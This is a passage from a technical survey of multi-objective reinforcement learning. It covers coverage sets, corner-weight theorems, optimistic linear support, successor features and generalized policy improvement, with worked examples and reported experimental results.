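Every stored policy has a region of weights in which no other stored policy beats it. The inequalities w·ψ ≥ w·ψ′, one for each other stored policy, and the limits of the simplex define this region, so it is a polytope. With two features, the regions are intervals. With three, they are polygons that tile a triangle. The corner weights are the vertices of these regions, and they include the corners of the simplex. With three features, the others are the points where three regions meet or where a border between two regions reaches an edge of the triangle.

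Cheng showed that the largest shortfall always occurs at a corner weight. The following proof uses the argument in Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011). In the region of a stored policy π, V_S(w) equals w·ψ for that one policy, which is linear. Subtracting a linear function from the convex function V* leaves a convex function, so the shortfall is convex throughout the region. Any w in the region is a weighted average of the region's vertices c₁, c₂ and so on, with weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on that sum to 1. Convexity then gives

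shortfall(w) ≤ λ₁·shortfall(c₁) + λ₂·shortfall(c₂) + … ≤ the largest shortfall at any of the vertices.

The same holds in every region, so no weight vector has a larger shortfall than the worst corner weight.

Suppose we have stored only A = (10, 0) and D = (0, 9) from the six routes. Their values are equal where 10w₁ = 9(1 − w₁), or w₁ = 9/19. At this corner weight both are worth 4.74 and B is worth 6.42, so the shortfall is 1.68. At the two ends of the simplex, A and D are optimal and the shortfall is zero. The comparison with B at the corner weight is therefore enough to establish that the pair's largest regret over the simplex is 1.68.

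The theorem also explains why testing the four corners of the weight box in Yang's example did not reveal the missing outcome. The better of the two stored outcomes changes where the second weight is zero, so (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are also corner weights, and at (1, 0) the missing outcome is better than both stored ones.

The proof needs a weight region with finitely many vertices. The simplex and the box qualify, but the ball has a curved boundary, and the largest shortfall may lie on it. For the ball, we can run the method on the box that contains it, since a complete set or regret bound for the box also holds for the ball.

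This suggests a loop that finds the optimal policy at a corner weight, adds it to the set if it improves on the stored policies there, recomputes the corner weights, and repeats until no unchecked corner weights remain. The largest shortfall is then zero, so the set is complete. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023), which presents a later variant, explains that the loop must end because there are finitely many deterministic policies, and therefore finitely many possible corner weights, and the algorithm never tests the same one twice.

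*Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) states the corresponding fact for a finished set. The weights for which an outcome is optimal form a convex region, and solving the weighted problem at the extreme points of these regions misses none of these outcomes. The final regions are not known in advance. Linear support finds them as it runs, so some of the weights it solves, like 9/19 above, are corner weights only temporarily.

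### Backing up whole sets of values

Cheng's loop solves the unmodified planning problem for one weight vector at a time, whereas Barrett and Narayanan changed the planning algorithm to handle all weight vectors at once.

They started from value iteration, a standard way to solve a Markov decision process when the transition probabilities are known. For a fixed w, it stores a number Q_w(s, a) for each state and action, the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. It improves these numbers by repeating the update

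Q_w(s, a) ← E[w·φ + γ max Q_w(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′ and the average E is over the next state s′. In convex hull value iteration, each Q(s, a) is a set of feature totals instead of a number, and the update becomes

Q(s, a) ← E[φ + γ hull(all vectors in Q(s′, a′) for any a′)].

Here "hull" keeps only the vertices of the convex hull. For each possible next state, the algorithm pools the sets of all the next actions, prunes the pool, and multiplies each remaining vector by the discount and the probability of reaching that state. It then forms every sum that takes one vector from each next state's set, and prunes again. Finally, it adds φ to each remaining vector.

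As an example of such an addition, suppose an action leads with equal probability to the place with the six routes or to a second place with two routes, whose totals are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With non-negative weights and no discounting, the first place contributes the four vectors A to D and the second contributes two. Adding each pair and halving the sum gives eight vectors. Pruning removes three of them, because no optimal plan combines A with (0, 1), or C or D with (1, 0). The remaining five correspond to the five policies we counted earlier for an agent that starts in either place with equal probability.

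The proof of correctness shows that, for any fixed w, each update changes the best value in each set exactly as ordinary value iteration would. This follows because the maximum over a union of sets is the largest of their separate maxima, the maximum over a sum of sets is the sum of their maxima, and pruning to the convex hull removes no maximum. Since this is true for every w, the sets converge to the optimal values for all weights.

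Barrett and Narayanan illustrate the result with a guinea pig that can reach one of four stashes of hay and carrot, with amounts (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). The last stash is never optimal, although no other stash has at least as much of both foods. As with route E, a lottery rules it out. Choosing (0.6, 0.6) with probability 2/3 and (1, 0) with probability 1/3 gives (0.73, 0.4) on average. Comparing vectors in pairs would miss this, so pruning needs a hull computation or a linear program.

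Their larger test has three reward features. An agent on a grid collects two resources and brings them home. Enemies on two squares attack with 10% probability, and an attacked agent receives a penalty and loses whatever it is carrying. Starting from the home square, six policies cover all non-negative weights. They differ in which resources the agent fetches and which enemies it avoids.

The method returns a set of totals for every state and action, so it provides coverage from every starting state. In each update, adding two sets of n vectors naively and pruning the result can take time of order n^(2⌊d/2⌋) when the number of features d is more than three. With four or five features this is n⁴, or 100 million for sets of 100 vectors. Barrett and Narayanan expected the extra work to be manageable with five features or fewer, but that depends on n, which during the run can exceed the final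 number of optimal policies.

They propose two ways to reduce the computation. If the sign of every weight is known, the algorithm needs only part of each hull, which on average halves the work for each feature. The algorithm can also store a reason for keeping or discarding each vector, such as a weight vector for which a kept vector is best. Once the values have nearly converged, checking the old reasons takes at most order n² time, and the algorithm rebuilds the hull only if one of them no longer holds.

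### Policies that are optimal for some possible reward

Another exact method came from research on rewards that a user has not fully specified. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, assume that the reward lies in a polytope, for example because each of its entries has a known lower and upper limit. A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward in the polytope. They wanted the set of these policies mainly to speed up the search for a single policy with the smallest maximum regret, but the set also covers every reward in the polytope.

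Their algorithm, πWitness, adapts an earlier method for partially observable problems. It begins with one policy that is optimal for an arbitrary reward. For each stored policy, each state s and each action a, it considers changing the policy to take a in s once and then continue as before. A linear program then searches the polytope for a reward under which the changed policy beats every stored policy. Such a reward is a witness that the set is incomplete. The algorithm solves the decision process for that reward, stores the optimal policy and continues the search.

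Checking these small changes is enough because, if a policy in a Markov decision process is not optimal for a reward, some change of this kind improves it. If the set is incomplete, then for some reward r the best stored policy is not optimal, and a small change to it gives a policy with a higher value for r. This new policy has a higher value than every stored policy at r, so the linear program for that change finds a witness. The argument assumes that the agent starts in every state with positive probability.

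πWitness solves the decision process once per policy in the final set, with no extra calls to confirm that the set is complete. Instead it solves a linear program for every combination of stored policy, state and action. The total run time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of nondominated policies, so everything depends on that number.

Regan and Boutilier measured it on randomly generated processes. With 64 states and a reward that added up contributions from one to four binary attributes of the state, the averages over 20 processes were:

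| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Run time of πWitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less. With a reward on two attributes, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of policies only from 3.5 to 11.3. These results agree with the polytope picture, in which the number of policies depends on the projection onto the features. When the reward could differ for every state and action, some processes with at most seven states and five actions had more than 1,000 nondominated policies.

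The growth with reward parameters is even steeper than it appears in the table. Each binary attribute has two parameters, one for each value, but the discounted times that the agent spends at the two values always sum to 1/(1 − γ). Each attribute therefore adds only one independent feature total, and the polytope in the last row has at most four dimensions. The table gives averages, but the number of policies varies widely between processes, with a standard deviation of 5,514 in the last row.

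Many of these policies contributed little. Regan and Boutilier changed the search order so that πWitness first examined changes to the policies that had improved the set most when added. In processes with 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies were enough to compute the minimax regret with a relative error below 2%, and finding them took less than two hours on average. Regan and Boutilier could state this error only because they had also computed the exact answer, since πWitness by itself gives no upper limit on what a partial set misses.

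They filled this gap in 2011 by applying Cheng's theorem to the reward polytope. Their algorithm computes the optimal value at every corner weight of the current set, adds the policy with the largest improvement and stops when no corner has a shortfall above a chosen threshold. Since the largest shortfall lies at a corner, the shortfall is then within the threshold for every reward in the polytope. In their tests, the largest shortfall fell to well under 1% of its initial value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000. The algorithm was faster than πWitness on small processes, though its advantage shrank as the number of reward parameters grew.

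### Optimistic linear support

The 2011 algorithm solves a complete decision process at each new corner before it decides which policy to add. Cheng's linear support algorithm for partially observable problems avoids this because it selects from a list of value vectors, so it checks a corner by comparing numbers. If each check is a long planning or training run, the order of the checks matters, and it would help to know in advance which corners could still yield a large improvement.

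Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015), in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination*, found a way to estimate this without calling the solver. In their problem, many agents each make one choice, such as which mine each village's van should drive to, and there is a payoff for each kind of ore. The outer algorithm, optimistic linear support, doesn't depend on this setting and needs only a solver that takes a weight vector and returns an optimal solution with its feature totals.

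The algorithm keeps a set S of solutions, a list of the weights it has already solved and a queue of weights still to solve. It begins with the corners of the simplex in the queue, at infinite priority, then repeats these steps:

1. Take the weight vector w with the highest priority from the queue, and call the solver on it.
2. If the solver returns totals ψ that S does not contain, delete from the queue every corner weight at which ψ beats S.
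3. Find the new corner weights. With d features, each is a point where ψ ties with d − 1 stored vectors, or where boundaries of the simplex replace some of those vectors. The algorithm solves a small system of linear equations for each candidate, and keeps the solutions that lie in the simplex and at which no stored vector beats ψ.
4. Add ψ to S, compute an optimistic bound for each new corner weight and put the corner in the queue if the possible improvement is larger than ε.

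The algorithm ends when the queue is empty or time runs out. It returns S together with the highest priority still in the queue.

The optimistic bound uses the solved weights. Suppose v is the vector of totals of some solution that the algorithm has not found. At each solved weight w′, the solver has established that no solution is worth more than V*(w′), so w′·v ≤ V*(w′). The bound for a queued weight w is the answer to the linear program

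maximize w·v subject to w′·v ≤ V*(w′) for every solved weight w′.

The upper bound at w is the highest value that any solution could have there without contradicting the solver's earlier answers. If w is an average of solved weights, w = λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + …, then a solution with value vector v has w·v = λ₁w₁·v + λ₂w₂·v + …, which is at most the same average of the optimal values at those weights. The linear program finds the average that gives the lowest limit. With two features, this limit lies on the straight line between the optimal values at the nearest solved weights on either side of w.

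The possible improvement at w is the bound minus V_S(w). Roijers and colleagues divide this by the bound to get a relative priority, so their ε is a fraction of the achievable value. The runs below use the absolute difference, which orders the weights the same way in this example.

The bound also covers weights that are not in the queue. Like V*, it is the maximum of a set of linear functions of w, so the proof of Cheng's theorem applies to it unchanged. The largest difference between the bound and V_S over the whole simplex is therefore at a corner weight. If no corner has a possible improvement above ε, then no weight vector has a regret above ε.

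### Seven calls for four routes

The algorithm proceeds as follows on the six routes, with w = (w₁, 1 − w₁). The certified gap is the largest possible improvement at any corner weight after the call. The last column gives the true largest regret of the stored set, which is not available to the algorithm.

| Call | w₁ | Solver returns | New corner weights | Certified gap | True largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
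| 1 | 1 | A | none | none yet | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | D | 9/19 | 4.74 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 9/19 | B | 1/3, 5/7 | 1.19 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1/3 | C | 1/5, 3/7 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 5 | 5/7 | A or B | none | 0.40 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/5 | C or D | none | 0.21 | 0 |
| 7 | 3/7 | B or C | none | 0 | 0 |

The first two calls show only that no route collects more than 10 of the first feature or 9 of the second. At best, a single route could have totals (10, 9), worth 9.47 at w₁ = 9/19, twice the 4.74 of the stored routes. The third call, made at that weight, finds B, worth 6.42, which rules out a (10, 9) route. The new corners are w₁ = 1/3, where the possible improvement is 1.19, and w₁ = 5/7, where it is 0.91. The algorithm tries 1/3 next because the possible improvement is larger there, and it finds C.

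The set is now complete, but the four answers so far do not prove it. A route with totals (10, 3.2) would be consistent with all of them, because it would tie with A at w₁ = 1 and with B at 9/19, and be worth less than the optimum at 0 and at 1/3. At w₁ = 5/7 it would be worth 8.06, while A and B are worth 7.14. Only a call at or near 5/7 can exclude it. The last three calls find no new routes, and together they reduce the certified gap from 0.91 to 0.

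If a regret of 1 is acceptable, the algorithm can stop after four calls, while the nearest-point grid needed ten training runs for the same guarantee. It still stores four routes, although A and C would have been enough. Optimistic linear support looks for the largest possible improvement at each step and does not search for the smallest set.

Ties can add a solver call. At w₁ = 1 the second feature has zero weight, so a seventh route with totals (10, −3) would tie with A, and the solver might return it instead. The algorithm would then find A at the corner weight 0.8, where A is worth 8 and both B and the seventh route are worth 7.4. It would finish after eight calls with the unneeded seventh route still in the set.

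### How many calls, and how much early stopping saves

Each solver call either finds a new policy or confirms that the stored policies are optimal at a corner weight. Roijers and colleagues therefore bound the number of calls by the number of policies in the final set plus the number of its corner weights. With two features, n policies have n − 1 corner weights between them, so the bound is 2n − 1 calls, or seven for the four routes. With three features, each new policy typically removes one corner weight and creates three, so there are about twice as many corner weights as policies, and the bound is about three calls per policy.

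With more than three features, most solver calls can be confirmation calls. Roijers and colleagues use polytope theory to bound their number, and the bound grows like n² for four or five features and like n³ for six or seven. πWitness avoids these calls by using linear programs that go through all states and actions. It therefore suits problems whose states fit in a table, while optimistic linear support also works with a black-box solver.

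Roijers and colleagues compared this outer loop with an algorithm that handles sets of vectors inside the solver, as convex hull value iteration does. On random problems with two payoffs, the outer loop was 16 times faster on average. Exact optimistic linear support was also faster with three payoffs, but with five, the method was slower even at ε = 0.1. The outer loop needed little more memory than the underlying solver, whereas the other algorithm had to store a set of vectors for every intermediate result.

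Early stopping saved a great deal of time with two payoffs. With 110 agents, the exact set had 44.5 vectors on average and took 71 seconds to compute. Allowing a 1% error reduced this to 5.5 vectors and 1.3 seconds. The savings shrank as the number of payoffs grew. These are the average set sizes for 25 agents with two actions each:

| Payoffs | Exact | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
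| 3 | 68.8 | 41.0 | 34.8 |
| 4 | 295.1 | 242.6 | 221.7 |

With four payoffs, a tolerance of 10% reduced the number of vectors by only a quarter. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the problems themselves, because the sizes count the vectors the algorithm had found when it could certify the tolerance. The run on the six routes shows that the certified gap can be much larger than the true gap, so much smaller sets with the same error may exist. The experiments also concern one-time choices by many agents, so they are only indirect evidence about policies for a Markov decision process.

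### From exact solvers to trained policies

The same three researchers, Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, soon applied the loop to sequential problems. *Point-Based Planning for Multi-Objective POMDPs* (2015) uses a version called optimistic linear support with alpha reuse, which computes an approximate set with an error bound for agents that have several objectives and cannot see the full state. In 2016, Mossalam and colleagues adapted the loop to deep reinforcement learning, where the solver is a neural network trained for the chosen weights. Alegre and colleagues cite both lines of work as the basis of their 2022 version, which uses successor features.

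Replacing an exact solver with training weakens the guarantee, as it did for the grid of weights. If training falls short of the optimum by at most η at each solved weight, the optimistic bound, which averages the recorded values, is too low by at most η, so a certified gap of ε means a regret of at most ε + η. This loss is mild if η is known, but η is usually unknown for a neural network, and the gap that the algorithm returns is then an estimate that may be too low.

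The check for new totals in step 2 causes a more practical problem. At w₁ = 5/7, an exact solver returns A or B, which are already in the set, but a training run would probably produce a policy whose totals differ slightly from both. The algorithm would treat that policy as new, add it to the set and create corner weights close to the existing ones, each of which would require another training run. An implementation therefore needs a tolerance so that it ignores improvements smaller than the training noise.

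*Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) builds this kind of tolerance into the algorithm, using relative errors. The algorithm also works through the corners of the current set, but rounds each corner weight before calling the solver and skips corners that earlier calls already cover well enough. If the solver always comes within a factor α of the optimum, the final set comes within a factor (1 + ε)·α for every non-negative weight vector. Like the bound with η, this guarantee requires a limit on the solver's error.

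## Combining stored policies with successor features (2017 to 2022)

So far, the agent has picked one stored policy once it knows the weights and followed it throughout. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues proposed generalized policy improvement (GPI), which lets the agent choose among the stored policies again at every step. GPI requires the value of every action under every stored policy for the new reward, which successor features let the agent calculate with little computation.

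### Learning successor features

Until now, ψ has stood for a policy's feature totals from the start. GPI needs them for each state and action. Let ψ(s, a) be the expected discounted feature totals if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy π afterwards. Then

ψ(s, a) = E[φ + γ ψ(s′, π(s′))],

where φ is the feature vector of the current step and s′ is the next state. This is the Bellman equation, the recursion behind most methods for estimating values, with the feature vector in place of the reward. Any such method can therefore learn ψ by treating each feature as a separate reward. After every step, the agent moves its estimate of ψ(s, a) slightly towards φ + γψ(s′, π(s′)). The step doesn't have to come from π, because π enters only through the next action, so the agent can use experience from one task to improve the successor features of all its policies.

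For a new weight vector w, the value of action a in state s is w·ψ(s, a). If the agent observes the rewards but not w, it can estimate w by regressing the rewards on the features.

The two-state example from the linear programming section shows what the agent gains from totals for each action. The agent starts in a state where it can stay or go, and going takes it to a second state for good. Let the first feature count steps in the starting state and the second count steps in the other state, with γ = 0.9. Suppose we have trained only the policy that always goes. Its successor features are

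ψ(go) = (1, 0) + 0.9·(0, 10) = (1, 9),

ψ(stay) = (1, 0) + 0.9·(1, 9) = (1.9, 8.1).

The second line is the result of staying for one step and then going, which the stored policy never does. So we can also evaluate single departures from that policy.

### The GPI theorem

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value, for the new reward, of taking a in s and following stored policy πᵢ afterwards, and let M(s, a) be the largest of these values over all stored policies. In each state, GPI takes the action with the highest M(s, a). The theorem states that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state:

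Q_GPI(s, a) ≥ M(s, a) for every state s and action a.

To prove it, suppose the agent takes a in s, reaches s′, and then stops with a final reward equal to the highest M(s′, b) over all actions b. This final reward is at least Qᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′)) for every stored policy πᵢ. The expected value of the immediate reward plus the discounted final reward is therefore at least E[r + γQᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′))], which equals Qᵢ(s, a). Since this holds for every i, that expected value is at least M(s, a).

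If the agent instead takes GPI's action in s′ and receives the lump sum one step later, the total cannot fall, by the same inequality. After k postponements, the lump sum is multiplied by γᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so the total approaches the value of taking a and then following GPI forever. That value is therefore at least M(s, a).

In the two-state example, GPI uses one stored policy, which always goes. For w = (1, 0), staying once is worth 1.9 and going is worth 1, so the agent stays. It makes the same comparison at every step, so it never leaves and collects 10, although the theorem guaranteed only 1.9. GPI stays whenever w₁ is larger than w₂, which is the optimal rule, so it needs only one stored policy, while the set-max policy needs two.

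If a single stored policy has the highest values in every state, GPI reduces to ordinary policy improvement on that policy. It gains more when different policies are best in different states. Hunt and colleagues point out in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) that the theorem holds however the values are obtained. Successor features matter because they save the agent from evaluating every old policy again for each new reward, which takes effort it could use to train a new policy.

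The theorem also shows that a set covering the rewards only from a given start distribution is enough for GPI, a question left open in the first section. GPI is at least as good as every stored policy from each starting state, so it is at least as good as the set-max policy on average over those states. GPI over a convex coverage set is therefore optimal for every allowed w, as Alegre and colleagues proved in 2022. In other states the stored policies may all be poor, and the theorem guarantees only that GPI is no worse there than the best of them.

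If the estimated values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε for γ = 0.9. Estimation error is a particular problem for GPI because taking the maximum over many policies favours overestimated values. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues addressed this by continuing to train the successor features of whichever policy currently determines the agent's action, so that overestimates do not persist.

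### How far a trained policy reaches

Their second theorem concerns the gap to the optimum. If the stored policies are optimal for the weight vectors w₁ to w_n, and φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, then GPI's loss on a new w is at most

2/(1 − γ) · φ_max · minᵢ ‖w − wᵢ‖.

The minimum is attained at the trained weight vector nearest to w. GPI is at least as good as the policy trained for that vector, so this is the nearest-point bound we used to count the policies in an ε-coverage set, except that it now holds from every state. It does not include any gain from combining policies. With estimation errors of up to ε, the bound grows by 2ε/(1 − γ).

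For a loss of at most ε, every allowed w must lie within ε(1 − γ)/(2φ_max) of a trained weight vector. Halving ε halves this radius and multiplies the number of training runs by about 2^d.

An experiment in the same paper used far fewer tasks than this requirement calls for. An agent moved through four rooms, picking up or avoiding objects of three classes on its way to a goal. Every 20,000 steps, the rewards for the three classes changed to new random values between −1 and 1. The agent stored one set of successor features for each of the 250 tasks. With γ = 0.95 and feature vectors of length at most 1, the factor in front of the distance is 40, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 1, the reward for reaching the goal, requires a trained weight vector within 0.025 of every possible task. Dividing the volume of the weight cube by the volume of a ball of that radius shows that this takes at least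 122,000 trained tasks.

With at most 250 stored policies, the agent's average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which did about twice as well as learning each task from scratch. The agent kept learning during each task and the experiment did not measure regret, so the result does not directly test the bound. But it suggests that the agent benefits from old policies long before the bound guarantees anything.

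The authors also suggested limiting the number of stored policies by adding a new one only if its weight vector is far enough from those already stored. However, distance can be a poor guide. Among the six routes, the best route changes from B to A at w₁ = 5/7, or about 0.714. The weights w₁ = 0.70 and w₁ = 0.73 are close together but have different optimal routes, while w₁ = 0.75 and w₁ = 1 are far apart but have the same one.

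The loss is still bounded when the rewards are not weighted sums of the features. If two rewards differ by at most δ on any step, the optimal value and the value of any fixed policy each differ by at most δ/(1 − γ) between them. A policy that is optimal for one reward therefore loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) on the other. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) extended the guarantees to tasks outside the linear family. For example, if a reward differs from w·φ by at most η on every step, treating it as w·φ adds at most 2η/(1 − γ) to the loss.

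### One policy in place of 2^d

In the earlier chain of d steps, where step k gives either +1 or −1 unit of feature k, the set-max policy needs 2^d stored policies to cover the weight ball. With GPI, any single policy is enough.

Whatever the agent does at step k, it moves on to step k + 1. For a stored policy π, the value of action a is therefore

w·φ(s, a) + γ · (value of π from the next state),

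and the second term is the same for both actions. GPI compares only the immediate rewards, so it takes +1 if the weight on that feature is positive and −1 if it is negative. This is optimal because no action affects what the agent can do later. The same argument holds in any environment where the action never influences the next state, even if the next state is random.

For d = 2, suppose the stored policy always takes −1 and w = (0.6, −0.8). Ignoring discounting, this policy earns −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2. At the first step, GPI compares 0.6 + 0.8 for the action +1 with −0.6 + 0.8 for the action −1, and takes +1. At the second step it takes −1. The total is 1.4, the optimum. With ten features, we need one stored policy instead of 1,024, and its successor features are a table of ten states, two actions and ten features, or 200 numbers.

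GPI over any single policy is also optimal in the six-route example for every weight vector in the ball. The agent makes only one decision, so the successor features of its six actions are the feature totals of the six routes, whichever route the stored policy takes. However, the agent must try every route to learn those totals. In this example, GPI reduces the number of policies to train and store but not the amount of exploration.

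The saving also appears in less contrived environments. In Deep Sea Treasure, a grid world where a submarine trades off treasure against time, Alegre and colleagues found that GPI over three trained policies reproduced every policy in the coverage set.

### When an action closes off later options

A single policy stops being enough once an early action limits later choices. Suppose the agent chooses among three of the routes at two forks. At the first, it either takes B = (8, 5) or walks on to the second, where it chooses between A = (10, 0) and D = (0, 9). Taking B rules out A and D. We store one policy, which walks on and takes A.

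At w = (0, 1), route B is worth 5. Walking on is worth 0 under the stored policy, which then takes A, so GPI chooses B. D would have given 9, and GPI would have chosen it if the agent had reached the second fork, where GPI compares A and D directly. At the first fork, GPI values walking on by the choice the stored policy would make later, even though GPI would make a better one.

On the simplex, the loss is 4 − 12w₁ when w₁ is below 1/3, and zero otherwise. Storing a second policy that takes D removes this loss, since the value of walking on is then the larger of the values of A and D. A coverage set needs three policies here, but GPI needs only two. It doesn't need a separate policy for B because B is a single action away from the stored policies.

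GPI saves less when the outcome depends on a long series of such choices. Suppose each route passes through n two-way forks in a tree, and every route is the only optimum for some weights. A coverage set then needs 2ⁿ policies. GPI only needs every route in the left half of the tree to appear in some stored policy, and likewise for the right half. A policy specifies an action at every fork, including those it does not reach, so one policy can contain a route from each half. GPI therefore needs 2^(n−1) policies, half as many, whereas in the chain it reduced 2^d to one.

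Even this saving depends on how the stored policies behave at forks they never reach. If we train a policy only from the start and it goes left, its choices in the right half may be poor. Methods such as the option keyboard, which learn how to combine policies instead of applying a fixed rule, can avoid some of these losses.

### Deciding whether to train another policy

When an agent with a few stored policies receives a new weight vector, it can reuse those policies or train a new one. The distance bound is usually too loose to help it decide. In *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, Nemecek and Parr (2021) found a tighter bound that uses the known optimal values at the weights the agent has already trained on.

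Suppose w = α₁w₁ + … + α_n w_n, with no negative coefficients. Any policy's value for w is the same weighted sum of its values for w₁ to w_n. As with the averages of solved weights in the last section, the optimal value for w is therefore at most α₁V*(w₁) + … + α_n V*(w_n), measured from the same start state. A linear program finds the coefficients that give the lowest bound:

minimize α₁V*(w₁) + … + α_n V*(w_n)

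subject to α₁w₁ + … + α_n w_n = w and every αᵢ ≥ 0.

Alegre and colleagues later proved that this program is the dual of the one that computes the optimistic bound in optimistic linear support, so the two always have the same optimal value.

Nemecek and Parr's lower bound is the highest value of any first action under any stored policy. The agent trains a new policy if the difference between the upper and lower bounds, divided by the absolute value of the lower bound, is more than a threshold η.

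For example, suppose we have trained on the six routes at w₁ = 1, 0 and 9/19 and found A, D and B. For the new weights (0.6, 0.4), the program mixes the first and third trained weights with coefficients 0.24 and 0.76, which gives an upper bound of 0.24·10 + 0.76·6.42 = 7.28. Route B is worth 6.8 at these weights, so the relative gap is about 7%. With η = 0.1, the agent keeps its three policies, which is correct because B is optimal. The program's bound limits the loss to 0.48, while the nearest-point bound, with 10 as the length of the longest ψ, limits it only to 3.57.

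Hunt and colleagues had already derived a similar upper bound for soft values, which add a bonus for acting randomly. Their bound includes a correction term for the differences between policies. Nemecek and Parr gave a counterexample showing that the bound does not carry over as the bonus shrinks to zero. Multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies the optimal values by the same constant but leaves the correction term unchanged, because that term depends only on the policies. Nemecek and Parr's own proof avoids the correction term.

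They tested the rule by presenting tasks to the agent in thousands of random orders. In a grid world with 12 objects, the agent started with a policy for each object, then faced 1,573 tasks that gave equal reward for two to five of the objects. At η = 0.1 it skipped about two thirds of the training runs but still learned over 500 new policies. The new upper bound was also much tighter than the one from the distance theorem, and this improvement was far larger than the remaining gap between the new upper and lower bounds.

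In a second grid world, the agent crossed seven types of terrain with different penalties. Tolerating a 1% gap reduced the number of stored policies by about a third over 128 tasks. The third environment was a simulated robotic arm with 12 targets, and neural networks represented the successor features. The lower bound hardly depended on the threshold, since the 12 initial policies were already close to optimal on the 286 later tasks. The upper bound improved only as the agent added policies, so at strict thresholds most of the extra training just confirmed that the existing policies were good enough.

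The rule's lower bound can underestimate GPI's value because it allows at most one free choice of action, at the start, before following a stored policy, while GPI chooses again at every step. In the chain environment, the rule could therefore keep requiring new policies even though GPI over any one of them is already optimal. To avoid this, the agent would have to measure GPI's value for the new weights, for instance by running GPI a few times.

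The relative threshold also depends on the zero point of the reward. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policies are optimal, but a constant that added 100 to the value of every route would shrink the 7% gap above to less than 0.5%. Nemecek and Parr included approximation error in their theorem but not in the decision rule they tested, so with neural networks the threshold is not a strict guarantee.

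### Limiting the estimates for untrained rewards

The linear program has no solution if the new weight vector lies outside the cone of the trained ones, which is the set of their sums with non-negative coefficients. If the agent has trained only on positive weights, the program therefore has no solution for any reward that penalizes a feature. Kim, Park and Kim (2022) extended the upper bound to these cases in *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*.

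They allow negative coefficients αᵢ but treat them differently. With a positive coefficient, the contribution of wᵢ is still at most αᵢ times the optimal value for wᵢ. With a negative one, the contribution is largest when the policy does as badly as possible on wᵢ. If Cᵢ is a number that no policy's value for wᵢ can fall below, the contribution is at most αᵢCᵢ. The full bound for taking action a in state s is

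U(s, a) = the sum over i of max{αᵢQ*ᵢ(s, a), αᵢCᵢ},

where Q*ᵢ is the optimal value for wᵢ. A safe choice for Cᵢ is the lowest possible reward per step divided by 1 − γ. The coefficients that give the lowest U again come from a linear program. The lower bound L(s, a) is the highest value under any stored policy, as in ordinary GPI.

Kim and colleagues used these bounds to correct a neural network that takes a weight vector as input and outputs successor features for a policy suited to it. Such a network can give estimates for weights it never trained on, but they may be far off. Constrained GPI replaces the network's estimate Q(s, a) with

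min{max{Q(s, a), L(s, a)}, U(s, a)}

and then takes the action with the highest result. This moves any estimate outside the range from L to U to the nearest end. The optimal value lies inside the range, so the correction can never increase the error. The method requires no further training, although the agent has to solve linear programs while it acts.

On the six routes, suppose the network has trained only on the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new weights are (1, −1). Route A is worth 10 and route B is worth 8 − 5 = 3. Even if the network estimated B at 12, the bound would reduce this to at most 8, since B earns 8 on the first feature and no route has a negative total on the second. The agent would then correctly choose A.

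In their main experiment, an agent collected objects on an 11 × 11 grid, with two or four classes of object. Kim and colleagues trained it only on tasks that rewarded one class and ignored the others, then tested it on every combination of weights 1 and −1. All but one of these tests lay outside the cone of the training tasks. Constrained GPI scored clearly higher than GPI with the same networks, whether GPI used the training weights, the new weights or both. The bounds changed these shares of the network's highest action values and of the agent's actions:

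| Object classes | Values raised to the lower bound | Values reduced to the upper bound | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.94% | 43.01% | 22.11% |
| 4 | 5.60% | 46.86% | 20.78% |

Almost half of the estimates were therefore above the upper bound. Kim and colleagues calculated the bounds from the network's own successor features at the training weights and ignored the errors in those features, so the bounds were also estimates. They also scaled each task's scores between the lowest and highest that any of their agents achieved, so the scores show which method was better but not how close it came to the optimum.

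Constrained GPI also outperformed GPI in a 3D environment that the agent saw only as images. The agent had to reach an object whose position changed between tasks, and it learned the features as well as the successor features. In one test, it trained on goals in the left half of a room and was tested on goals in the right half. In the other, it trained on nearby goals and was tested on distant ones. All methods did much worse on distant goals, which suggests that correcting the estimates cannot fully make up for training on too narrow a range of tasks.

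The GPI theorem also bounds the loss of constrained GPI. If we apply it to a single policy, the unknown optimal one for the new weights, the error in the corrected values is at most the largest difference between U and L in any state, so the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times that difference. This guarantee is useful only when U and L are close in every state. U can be very loose when the lowest possible reward is far below what any sensible policy would earn, and Kim and colleagues suggest learning the minimum values during training to tighten it.

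## Training policies against the worst-case reward (2003 to 2021)

How well stored policies transfer depends on which rewards the agent trained on. One way to choose those rewards is to find the reward on which the stored policies do worst, train a new policy on it, and repeat. The idea comes from planning against an opponent.

### Planning against an adversary

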